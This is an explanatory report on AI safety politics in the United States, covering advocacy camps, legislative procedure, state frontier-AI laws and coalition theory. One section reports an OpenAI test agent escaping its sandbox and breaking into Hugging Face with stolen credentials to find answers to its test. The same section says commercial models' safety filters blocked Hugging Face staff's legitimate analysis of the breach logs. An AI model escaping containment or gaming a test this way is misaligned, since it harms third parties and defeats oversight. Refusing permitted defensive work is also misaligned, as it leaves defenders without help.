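# Political strategy and coalition-building for AI safety: what a credible vision for governance would need

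## Who wants AI regulated, who opposes it, and how opinion becomes law

Safety advocates are people and groups who seek public policy mainly to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI), meaning mass casualties or damage on a comparable scale. Some also fear existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over AI systems. Advocates worry that a handful of companies, the frontier developers, train the most capable models without understanding in detail how those models arrive at their results. Laws usually identify these companies by computing power or revenue. As models become able to work for hours or days without supervision, advocates fear that one might pursue an aim nobody intended and get around attempts to stop it, or might give a malicious user the means for an attack that once only a state could mount.

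In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a bestseller about this worry. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, most people who shared the worry still kept to research and private talks with executives and officials, partly because they thought public attention might start the race they hoped to prevent. Since 2023 many of them have turned to public politics, through protests, state bills, mass campaigns and election spending. Other groups with grievances about AI were already politically active.

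### The incidents of 2026

Until the summer of 2026, safety advocates argued mostly from what might happen. Then, on 16 July, Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share AI models and code, announced that an AI agent (a model that carries out long chains of actions by itself) had broken into its systems. Hugging Face did not know whose agent it was. Five days later, OpenAI said its models were responsible.

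The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports OpenAI's account of the breach. The company was testing models internally in a sealed-off computing environment, including an unreleased model without the standard safety filters. The agent being tested escaped by exploiting a flaw in software that handles code packages, identified Hugging Face as a likely source of answers to its test, and broke in using stolen credentials and a second, previously unknown flaw. Hugging Face gave a different account of the entry, saying it came through a malicious dataset. Its staff tried to use commercial frontier models to analyse more than 17,000 logged events, but the models' safety filters blocked the work, so they switched to an open-weight model they could run themselves.

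The known damage was small next to what safety advocates fear. Hugging Face found unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials, and no sign of tampering with its public models. But the agents gained this access without anyone telling them to. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's technical report in August also showed that the company had missed several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

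Politicians had acted before that report appeared. Within days of OpenAI's admission, members of both parties proposed an AI Kill Switch Act that would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down frontier models (Sweezy, 2026, *Lawmakers Push AI Kill Switch Bill Following OpenAI Security Breach*). In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the frontier developer Anthropic, publicly resigned and said that Anthropic and OpenAI were more focused on beating their rivals than on safety. The same week Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an investigation of OpenAI, and Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, demanded that federal cybersecurity agencies get the information needed to assess the company's models. Scripps News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* describes the senators' actions as responses to both the breach and the resignation.

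Hawley then held a hearing titled "Rogue AI" on 30 September. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined an invitation to testify. Hawley wanted developers to be liable for damage as other manufacturers are, saying "if you break it, you pay for it" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, dismissed the White House's alternative, a "morally binding" safety pledge by companies, as unenforceable. The hearing ended without agreement on next steps (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*).

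Senators at that hearing also disagreed about whether slowing AI would give China the lead. Their disagreement is a good example of how framing works, where a frame is the aspect of an issue that a message puts first. A senator who thinks first about the escaped agents ends up favoring liability and controls, while one who thinks first about China can look at the same agents and conclude that America should not slow down.

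### The camps

Safety advocates disagree about how much to ask for. Chris Painter, who heads METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, asked Hawley's panel for more public information on what models can do, how well safeguards work and when agents misbehave. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, has written a similar bill that would make companies publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect employees who disclose problems, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, goes further and wants government to have the authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

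Others, including PauseAI, campaign for development itself to stop. Between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people called for the same outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026, though one of their demands was that company heads commit to a pause if everyone else does too. The bill closest to a halt, from Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas, would ban superintelligent AI outright and pause advanced development until a federal regulator has set safety rules. Common Dreams' *Hawley Probe Into AI Breakout Called an Important Step* quotes Casar as saying that AI "is less regulated than the average food truck".

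Another group of critics thinks talk of catastrophe distracts from harm that AI does now, such as biased decisions about jobs and credit, surveillance, deepfakes and damage to children. Ramzanali and Lenhart make a careful version of this case in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (2026). They argue that Congress never wrote proper rules for the markets on which AI depends, such as data brokers, cloud computing, search and app stores. They concede that a law for a few frontier developers may be necessary, but it would leave those markets as they are. They want a new expert agency with powers over safety testing, competition and data protection. Federal protection against the bias that concerns these critics is also shrinking. In August 2026 the Federal Trade Commission dropped the legal theory that a practice can be discriminatory because of its effects, according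 to the law firm Jones Walker's note *AI After The Midterms, Or "What Divided Government Changes For Companies"* (2026). The two groups are closer than their quarrels suggest. Public Citizen, a consumer organisation, praised Hawley's investigation and called for binding safeguards.

Unions want a say over how employers use AI and protection for the workers it displaces. Creative workers also want companies to get their consent and pay them when using their work or likeness, and Hollywood's writers and actors struck in 2023 partly over these issues. Catastrophic risk from AI is seldom the top priority for either group.

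Populists on the left and the right are concerned first with who holds power. Sanders and Steve Bannon, a close ally of President Donald Trump, both want federal action on AI. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that problems with jobs, children, surveillance and data centres are symptoms, and that the underlying disease is "an unaccountable set of billionaire investors and executives". People fighting a noisy data centre in their neighbourhood are part of the same revolt, even though they may have no view on superintelligence.

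On the other side, companies and investors want one light national standard. The best argument from Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology firms, is that rules can conflict. Some online-safety laws require a site to verify its users' ages, while others restrict the personal information it would need to do so. Each state could also define an AI product differently. The cost would fall hardest on small firms, and some might leave a state. CCIA's chief economist estimates that overriding state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that this figure rests on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

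This camp asks Congress for preemption, a federal law that overrides state laws on the same matter. For example, the draft bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in June 2026 would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required audits of the leading developers twice a year. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) named labour unions and consumer advocates in its account of the revolt that followed. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. A milder form, floor preemption, overrides weaker state laws and lets stricter ones stand.

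The camp also has money for elections through Leading the Future, a super PAC network backed by venture capitalists and AI executives. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. By spring 2026, Leading the Future had reported raising more than $75 million and claimed $140 million.

Free-market sceptics overlap with the companies but have reasons of their own. They expect the technology to change before officials' rules take effect, and the largest firms to cope best with the paperwork. They also think that delaying a medicine or a productivity gain does harm that nobody counts. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has gone further and called efforts to publicise AI risk "propaganda". The Trump administration is mostly in this camp, preferring fast development and voluntary commitments.

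Frontier developers do not fit in any one of these places. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed in the summer of 2026 a self-regulatory body like the one that oversees American stockbrokers, and Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the idea. The same people have disagreed on actual bills. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill, in 2024, while Musk supported it. Musk's company xAI later sued over Colorado's AI Act. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) mentions the case among the attacks on state laws.

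### From opinion to law in the United States

Most Americans say they want AI slowed or regulated, but this has produced little federal law so far. One reason is salience, or how much an issue matters to voters relative to others. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reported that 55 per cent of respondents to a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll thought slowing AI development would be a good thing, while 13 per cent thought it would be a bad thing. But in November, voters named the economy, health care and the war with Iran as their top issues, according to News India Times' *Voters punish Trump with historic swing to Democrats; Ramaswamy defeated in Ohio*. More than half of respondents to an NBC exit poll did say that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate, though, so AI's measured salience depends a good deal on how pollsters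 ask about it.

Whether opinion becomes law also depends heavily on procedure. A bill normally goes first to a House or Senate committee, whose chair decides whether it gets a hearing or a vote, so one chair can hold it up. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, House and Senate leaders had agreed by December 2026 to add three bills restricting sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China to the annual defence bill, but the bills were still waiting on Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee. Chairs guard this power, and some incoming House chairs were already lobbying against a special panel on AI that would take work away from their committees.

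After committee, a bill needs a simple majority in the House. Most bills need 60 of 100 votes in the Senate, because that is what it takes to end a filibuster, in which a minority prolongs debate to block a vote. Both chambers must pass the same text, which the president can veto. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, but their 56 senators are four short of ending a filibuster and eleven short of overriding a veto, and Trump has vowed to veto their bills, as AP's *Democrats win the US House and Senate* reported.

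Sponsors therefore look to attach their measures to a bill that the president would find hard to veto, such as the defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), argues that Trump wants the military money in the bill and will have to accept almost anything attached to it. This approach can fail, as it did a year earlier, when the chipmaker Nvidia, with White House backing, successfully lobbied to keep a similar chip measure out of the defence bill.

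Congress can also act without passing an AI law. Committees can subpoena documents, spending bills can increase or cut funding for the agencies that test models, and the Senate can refuse to confirm a president's nominees. Presidents can also act without an AI law. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, then lifted the restriction within weeks after informal negotiations. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite this episode as a warning about rules that aren't set out in a statute.

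States do not have to wait for any of this. Their legislatures introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, by CCIA's count. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 although CCIA had asked him to veto it. Fiefia calls the states "laboratories of democracy", and the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. States can also undo their own laws, as Colorado did in May 2026 when it replaced its 2024 act with one that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, considers much weaker.

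The obstacles are different elsewhere. In the United Kingdom, the government normally commands a majority in the House of Commons and controls its timetable, so a bill that ministers want usually passes. The House of Lords can delay most bills by about a year, but nobody can veto them in practice. Advocates therefore have to win over the cabinet, and have few other routes if it is unwilling. In the European Union, the Commission drafts the law, and both the elected Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit, must agree to it. The AI Act took more than three years, from its proposal in April 2021 to its entry into force in August 2024. An EU regulation applies directly in every member state and overrides conflicting national law.

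### Chronology, 2014 to December 2026

- 2014: Nick Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*.
- December 2015: Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others found OpenAI.
- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- March 2023: The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, publishes an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.
- May 2023: The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic sign a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI.
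- November 2023: The United Kingdom hosts the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park.
- May 2024: A bipartisan Senate working group recommends at least $32 billion for AI development and safeguards.
- August 2024: The EU's AI Act enters into force.
- September 2024: California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoes SB 1047.
- 1 July 2025: The Senate strips the state-law moratorium from the budget bill.
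- September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53, a transparency law for frontier developers.
- 11 December 2025: Trump signs Executive Order 14365, which directs the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.
- 20 March 2026: The White House asks Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
- 10 April 2026: An attacker throws a Molotov cocktail at Altman's San Francisco home.
- 14 May 2026: Colorado replaces its AI Act.
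- 4 June 2026: Obernolte and Trahan release their draft bill.
- 16 July 2026: Hugging Face discloses the intrusion.
- 21 July 2026: OpenAI says that its models were responsible.
- 23 July 2026: Obernolte and Trahan introduce the FRONTIER Act.
- September 2026: Coxon resigns from Anthropic; Hawley opens his investigation; Sanders and Casar announce their bill.
- 30 September 2026: Hawley's subcommittee holds its hearing on rogue AI.
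- 3 November 2026: Democrats win both chambers of Congress.
- 19 November 2026: Trahan publishes an outline that changes the FRONTIER Act to floor preemption.
- November 2026: House members from both parties launch an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus.
- 3 December 2026: Scott approves the inclusion of the three chip bills in the defence package.

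## Deciding what to ask for

Safety advocates can ask frontier developers for anything from a voluntary promise to a halt in development. Between these extremes, American states have passed laws that require companies to publish safety plans, report incidents and hire outside auditors. California's legislature also passed a bill that would have made companies liable for releasing a dangerous model, but the governor vetoed it.

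### From a promise to a halt

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the pledge that Blumenthal dismissed as unenforceable. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company should monitor what its models can do during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor, and make a board committee responsible for getting problems fixed. One clause, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), commits companies to ensure their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

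On paper this covers more ground than most state laws do, but nobody outside a company could tell whether it had complied. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the signatories agreed on no common auditor or testing method, and none of the four commitments includes publishing the auditor's findings. A company that ignored the accord would break no law. Basu (2026) summarized the terms as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

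California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, turns some promises of this kind into legal duties. It applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and its heavier duties fall on developers that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, such a company must publish a framework describing how it tests for catastrophic risk, what safeguards it applies and how it protects unreleased models from theft. It must also summarise its risk assessments whenever it releases a new model, and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The company decides what goes into the framework and can loosen it later, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. If it doesn't follow the framework, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation,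 which is less than 0.2 per cent of the company's annual revenue.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027. The legislature's original bill allowed penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. As Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains, the final version cut these to $1 million and $3 million and adopted California's revenue threshold for deciding which developers count as large.

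In July 2026 Illinois enacted SB 315, the first state law to require outside audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). From 2028, large developers must hire an auditor every year. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the developer and auditor from holding a financial interest in each other and forbids tying the fee to the result. The auditor may see unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving the report.

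But the company still picks and pays its auditor, a conflict of interest that worries Utah lawmakers working on Fiefia's bill. The auditor also checks compliance with the law, which mostly means whether the company follows its own framework, so a company that reliably follows a weak framework could pass. Schruers, the trade-group head, raised a similar problem on the panel that Keith covered, saying that lawmakers must first define what an audit would measure. He suggested borrowing from established bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization.

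SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have regulated the decision to release a model as well as the related paperwork. It would have imposed duties on developers before training began, barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and exposed them to damages.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York | SB 315, Illinois |
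|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100m in training cost | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500m in revenue | Frontier developers above $500m in revenue | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500m in revenue |
| Outside audit | Yearly from 2026 | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
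| Highest civil penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m | $1m, then $3m |

A halt would go further than all of these. The Superintelligence Statement, published by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. The statement was not binding, but four nonprofits sought a binding court order in a lawsuit filed in San Francisco on 12 November 2026. The Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI want a judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX from developing or releasing new models. Their lawyer, the former New Jersey attorney general Matthew Platkin, told Common Dreams that the companies are causing a public nuisance,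 which is an unreasonable interference with rights shared by the whole public.

A lawsuit is attractive while Congress is stuck because it does not require a majority in any legislature. But the AI safety groups suing five of the world's largest technology companies need a judge who will freeze those companies' main work based on very general law. National Herald's *AI safety groups sue 5 tech giants* reports that the groups rely on California's unfair competition statute and claim to have diverted resources from other work to deal with harms from AI.

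### From SB 1047 to SB 53

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. It also covers fine-tuned versions (existing models trained further on new data) if the fine-tuning was expensive enough. The bill defines "critical harm" to include mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The term also includes mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model committing what would be a crime with little human supervision, as well as other harms of comparable gravity.

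Before training such a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, build in the ability to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol specific enough for an outsider to check. Before release, the developer would have had to test whether the model could cause critical harm and keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. A senior executive would have had to sign a yearly statement of compliance. Companies renting out large computing clusters would have had to find out who their biggest customers were and whether those customers meant to train a covered model.

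The attorney general could have sued for damages and court orders. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the civil penalty could have reached 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30 per cent for a repeat violation. For the cheapest model the bill covered, those limits would have been $10 million and $30 million. New York's legislature later chose the same figures but then gave them up.

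The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* names Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most prominent researchers, among its supporters. OpenAI and the state's chamber of commerce opposed it. CalChamber (2024) called AI safety rules "critical" but said this bill would have stifled innovation and endangered California's position as the industry's global hub.

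The text gives that complaint some support, especially for companies that publish their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The ban on risky releases covered copies that other people had modified, unless those people had spent enough on the changes to count as developers themselves. A company would therefore have had to judge in advance what strangers might do with its model, and could have been sued if it judged carelessly. Supporters could answer that a published model cannot be recalled, so companies should consider modified copies before release.

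Newsom (2024) gave different reasons in *SB 1047 Veto Message*. He objected that a threshold based on size could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove at least as dangerous as large ones. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was making critical decisions or working in a high-risk setting, and so applied strict standards to a large model's most trivial uses. He wanted adaptable rules based on evidence about where the technology was heading. But he agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe, and the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported that he had recruited experts to help the state on the day of the veto.

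Wiener returned in 2025 with SB 53, and Newsom signed it. The new law does not ban risky releases, require audits or a shutdown capability, mandate checks on cloud customers, or provide damages for harm. It keeps transparency reports, incident reports, whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster.

SB 53 kept features that Newsom had objected to when he vetoed SB 1047. It still has a size threshold of 10^26 operations, and the revenue threshold narrows its main duties further, so it excludes the small, specialised models that worried him. It also doesn't distinguish between high-risk and trivial uses. It is less adaptable than SB 1047, which required a state agency to update the computing threshold by regulation every year. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology can only recommend a new definition to the legislature.

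One of the reasons Newsom gave for vetoing SB 1047, a lack of evidence, does fit with his signing SB 53. Lawmakers wrote into SB 53 that they had drawn on the report his experts produced, and collecting incident reports and risk assessments, as the law does, is a reasonable first step toward getting that evidence. Still, the simplest explanation for his signing SB 53 is that it requires much less of companies than SB 1047 would have. If advocates had taken the veto message at face value and rewritten the threshold but kept liability, they might well have lost again.

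SB 53, the smaller law, was more widely accepted than SB 1047. Anthropic, which had given SB 1047 only qualified support, endorsed SB 53 before it passed. Newsom offered it as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and New York and Illinois used much of it. Dougherty (2026) reported that Illinois lawmakers estimated the three states make up roughly 40 per cent of the American AI market. However, the trade groups still want preemption.

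### Did asking for more help?

Some advocates think SB 1047 moved the middle ground, making a transparency law, SB 53, look moderate a year later. On the day of the veto, the bill's sponsors, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, already claimed in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024) that it had put AI safety at the front of a national movement. A less flattering reading is that only a bill like SB 53 could ever have passed, and that trying SB 1047 first delayed it by a year.

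The votes don't fit the second interpretation very well. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* lists SB 1047's final margins as 48 to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate. LegiScan's *CA SB53* lists the Senate's last vote on SB 53 as 29 to 8. Senators were about as willing to pass the large demand, SB 1047, as the small one, SB 53. The governor's veto stopped SB 1047. The Senate had the two-thirds needed to override him, but the Assembly was six votes short.

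Illinois and New York have also passed some of what California dropped. Illinois enacted yearly audits, and both states set a 72-hour deadline for incident reports. The Hugging Face breach can't explain the Illinois law, because Governor JB Pritzker signed it ten days before anyone disclosed the breach.

It is harder to show that SB 1047 caused any of this. According to SB 53's findings, the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, so a law requiring them to do so may have been politically achievable all along. Newsom received no pure transparency bill in 2024, so we can't know whether he would have signed one.

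New York's experience also suggests that a modest law in one state can limit what another state passes. Davis Polk, a law firm, notes that Governor Kathy Hochul approved the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law. California's advocates had accepted that law as a compromise to build on, but it partly limited what their allies in New York could win. Modest bills can also fail. Fiefia had to withdraw his Utah proposal in 2026, though it is about as mild as SB 53.

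These cases are too few to support even a best guess, but one modest account fits them all. SB 1047 left behind an experienced author and a set of drafted clauses, and two of its three sponsors went on to sponsor SB 53, according to the California Legislature's analysis of that bill. Other states could then adopt the clauses their own governors would tolerate. On this account, asking for more helped later bills, whether or not it changed anyone's idea of the middle ground.

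### When the useful rule keeps changing

Anton Leicht argues in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that a movement's demand, whatever its size, can become outdated. Useful AI policy depends on facts that keep changing, such as how good Chinese models are, or how much of a model's ability comes from initial training rather than later refinement or extra computing while it answers a question. A small group of experts can revise its recommendations more easily than a popular movement can, because people join a movement for a specific demand and judge its success by that demand. When leaders drop it, members feel betrayed and the movement splits. If a movement had formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or around a threshold of 10^25 operations, Leicht thinks its demand would already be unworkable.

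A fixed computing threshold can miss capabilities it was meant to cover as training becomes more efficient. Suppose that developers need a third as much computing each year to train the same capability. After three years, a capability that once took 10^26 operations would take 10^26 / 3^3, or about 3.7 × 10^24, and a law that still starts at 10^26 would miss it. If efficiency improved sixfold a year instead, the capability would take only 10^26 / 6^3, or about 4.6 × 10^23 operations. The gap can matter before a law is fully in force. Pritzker signed SB 315 about eighteen months before its main duties begin, and over that time the computing needed would fall from 10^26 operations to roughly 1.9 × 10^25 at the threefold rate and 6.8 × 10^24 at the sixfold rate.

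How much this matters depends on what the threshold is for. Leading companies keep using more computing, so a fixed threshold will keep covering their newest and most capable models, but it will miss followers who reproduce an older capability with less computing. That may be good enough for years if the worry is that the most advanced model will do something nobody has seen before. But if the worry is a model that can help someone make a biological weapon, the followers' models are as dangerous as the leader's was, unless defences have improved in the meantime.

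A company can also work out before training whether a computing threshold applies to it. Newsom prefers a test based on a system's actual risk, but a company can't know that risk until the model exists, which is too late for any duty meant to apply during training. A revenue threshold is also easy to apply and doesn't weaken as training gets cheaper, but it lets a well-funded laboratory with little revenue escape the main duties. The choice of test also determines which companies bear the costs.

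The best reply to Leicht is that a movement can demand an institution and let it set the thresholds. The demand "Create a regulator that can stop a dangerous release" can stay the same for decades while the regulator changes its thresholds and tests every year. Ramzanali and Lenhart already want a new agency, and Sanders and Casar would make the end of their pause depend on a regulator's rules. New York has taken a small step in this direction with the RAISE Act, which gives a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services the authority to make rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

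SB 1047 shows how poor drafting can undermine such a delegation. The agency could have lowered the computing threshold each year, but the statute fixed the minimum cost at $100 million, adjusted only for inflation. Suppose that 10^26 operations cost exactly $100 million. At the same price per operation, an equivalent model three years later would cost $3.7 million at the threefold rate and under $500,000 at the sixfold rate. Both figures are below the minimum cost, so the agency could not have covered that model by lowering the computing threshold.

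The agency's regulations would also have needed approval from a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. The governor would have appointed five members and could have dismissed them at will, so Newsom, who thought the bill misguided, would have controlled a majority of the board responsible for keeping it up to date. Companies also object to delegation because they would be agreeing to rules nobody has written yet.

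Leicht also argues that road-safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone could see whether deaths were falling. Supporters of AI safety can't see whether the risk of human extinction is falling, so they can't tell whether a change of demand is progress or a sell-out. An agency would only partly solve this problem. Official incident counts might eventually help. California must publish anonymised figures every year from 2027, and Illinois from 2029. But both states define an incident so narrowly that the counts could stay near zero even if many alarming events occurred.

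### Signs of a badly chosen demand

One warning sign in a proposal is that nobody outside the company could discover a violation. The White House accord has this defect, and so does the federal government's voluntary scheme for reviewing models before release. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that Trump's June 2026 order asks for a month of early access to advanced models, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. The framework for those reviews was confidential, and in September advocacy groups used Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) to ask Trump to release it. Anyone who had campaigned for "government review before release" had in a sense won, but could not find out what the reviews involved. Violations of a ban on superintelligence would also be hard to identify,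 because there is no agreed test for when a model has become superintelligent.

Another sign is a number or date that nobody is in charge of changing. This applies to fixed thresholds and to concessions that advocates make in return for a law. Fiefia objected to the federal proposal's three-year freeze on state laws, arguing that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

A coalition can also win a demand and find that nothing has changed. SB 53 was in force when OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face, so the breach is a fair test of the law. The law counts four things as a critical safety incident. Three involve death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, none of which occurred here. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, except where an evaluation was designed to bring out that behaviour. OpenAI could at least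 have argued that the law did not require it to report the breach.

SB 1047 would have done somewhat better. Its definition of an incident included a model acting without a user's request and a critical failure of a model's controls, if either demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. But its strongest clause, the ban on risky releases, exempted a developer's own training and reasonable testing, and the agent escaped during an internal test. The more general clauses, on reasonable care and the ability to shut a model down, might still have applied.

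## Working out who pays and who benefits

SB 1047 would have put most of its costs on a few companies and spread its benefit, a lower chance of disaster, over everyone. Many political scientists would have predicted trouble for the bill for that reason alone. They usually draw their explanation from the economist Mancur Olson, who asked in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups with a lot at stake so often beat large groups whose members each have a little at stake.

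Olson's answer starts from the fact that everyone gets the benefit of a law whether or not they worked for it. Suppose a bill would cost five companies $100 million each, and a $20 million lobbying campaign would have an even chance of killing it. The campaign is worth $50 million to each company, so any one of them would pay for all of it. Suppose the same bill is also worth $10 to each of 100 million households, for a total of $1 billion, twice what the companies would lose. A household that gives $20 to the campaign for the bill hardly changes the odds and can gain at most $10. Each household does best by leaving the work to others, so the bill fails.

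Olson thought large groups could escape this problem if they compelled people to join, or gave members something outsiders couldn't get, such as a union's insurance. His theory is worse at explaining people who act from conviction, such as safety advocates, who would gain no more from a safer world than anyone else.

### Wilson's table

The political scientist James Q. Wilson pointed out in the 1970s that a policy's costs and benefits can each be concentrated or diffuse. He expected a different kind of politics in each of the four combinations.

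| | A few people benefit | Most people benefit a little |
|---|---|---|
| **A few people pay** | Interest-group politics: both sides organise and fight. Example: data-centre limits | Entrepreneurial politics: nothing passes until someone rouses the public. Examples: frontier safety rules, chatbot rules for children |
| **Most people pay a little** | Client politics: the beneficiaries lobby quietly and usually win. Example: preemption | Majoritarian politics: the result follows general opinion. Example: a dividend for every adult, paid from general taxes |

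Frontier safety rules need what Wilson called an entrepreneur, a politician or campaigner who speaks for the unorganised majority, usually with the help of a scandal. The lawyer Ralph Nader did this for car safety in the 1960s, and Scott Wiener has done so for AI safety in California. Wilson's account also implies that such rules will weaken after they pass, because the public loses interest while the companies stay engaged. New York's governor weakened the RAISE Act even sooner, by making her approval conditional on changes.

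Chatbot rules for children belong in the same cell but should pass more easily, because the victims are identifiable and have parents to speak for them. Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, compares the Democrats' attacks on chatbots that give children dangerous advice to the campaign against tobacco companies in the 1990s. But the rules would burden users as well as companies, since age checks affect every user. The Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, also expects the urge to "do something" about chatbots to produce bills that threaten privacy and free expression.

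The Senate rejected the moratorium on state AI laws by 99 votes to 1. Preemption should have been easy to pass, because a few developers would gain a lot while the residents of each state would lose protections that most of them had never heard of. One explanation is that the losses were less diffuse than they looked. Governors and state legislators, who are well organised, stood to lose power, and other groups had state laws of their own to defend. A month before the vote, *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation* (Haykel, 2025) assessed which enacted state laws the moratorium would void in five areas, including children's online safety and the government's own use of AI. A parents' group could use such an analysis to see exactly what it would lose. By January 2026, the free-market groups that signed Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations*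 (2026) were asking only for "targeted" and temporary preemption.

### What each group stands to lose

Large developers lose little if they must publish safety frameworks they were already writing. Liability could cost them far more, depending on how much harm their models did. Limits on data center construction would also hurt them. OpenAI has secured 8 gigawatts of capacity at a planned campus in Ohio that may cost more than $500 billion, according to a CNBC report cited in UA.News' *US voters backed restrictions on data centers in 40 votes*.

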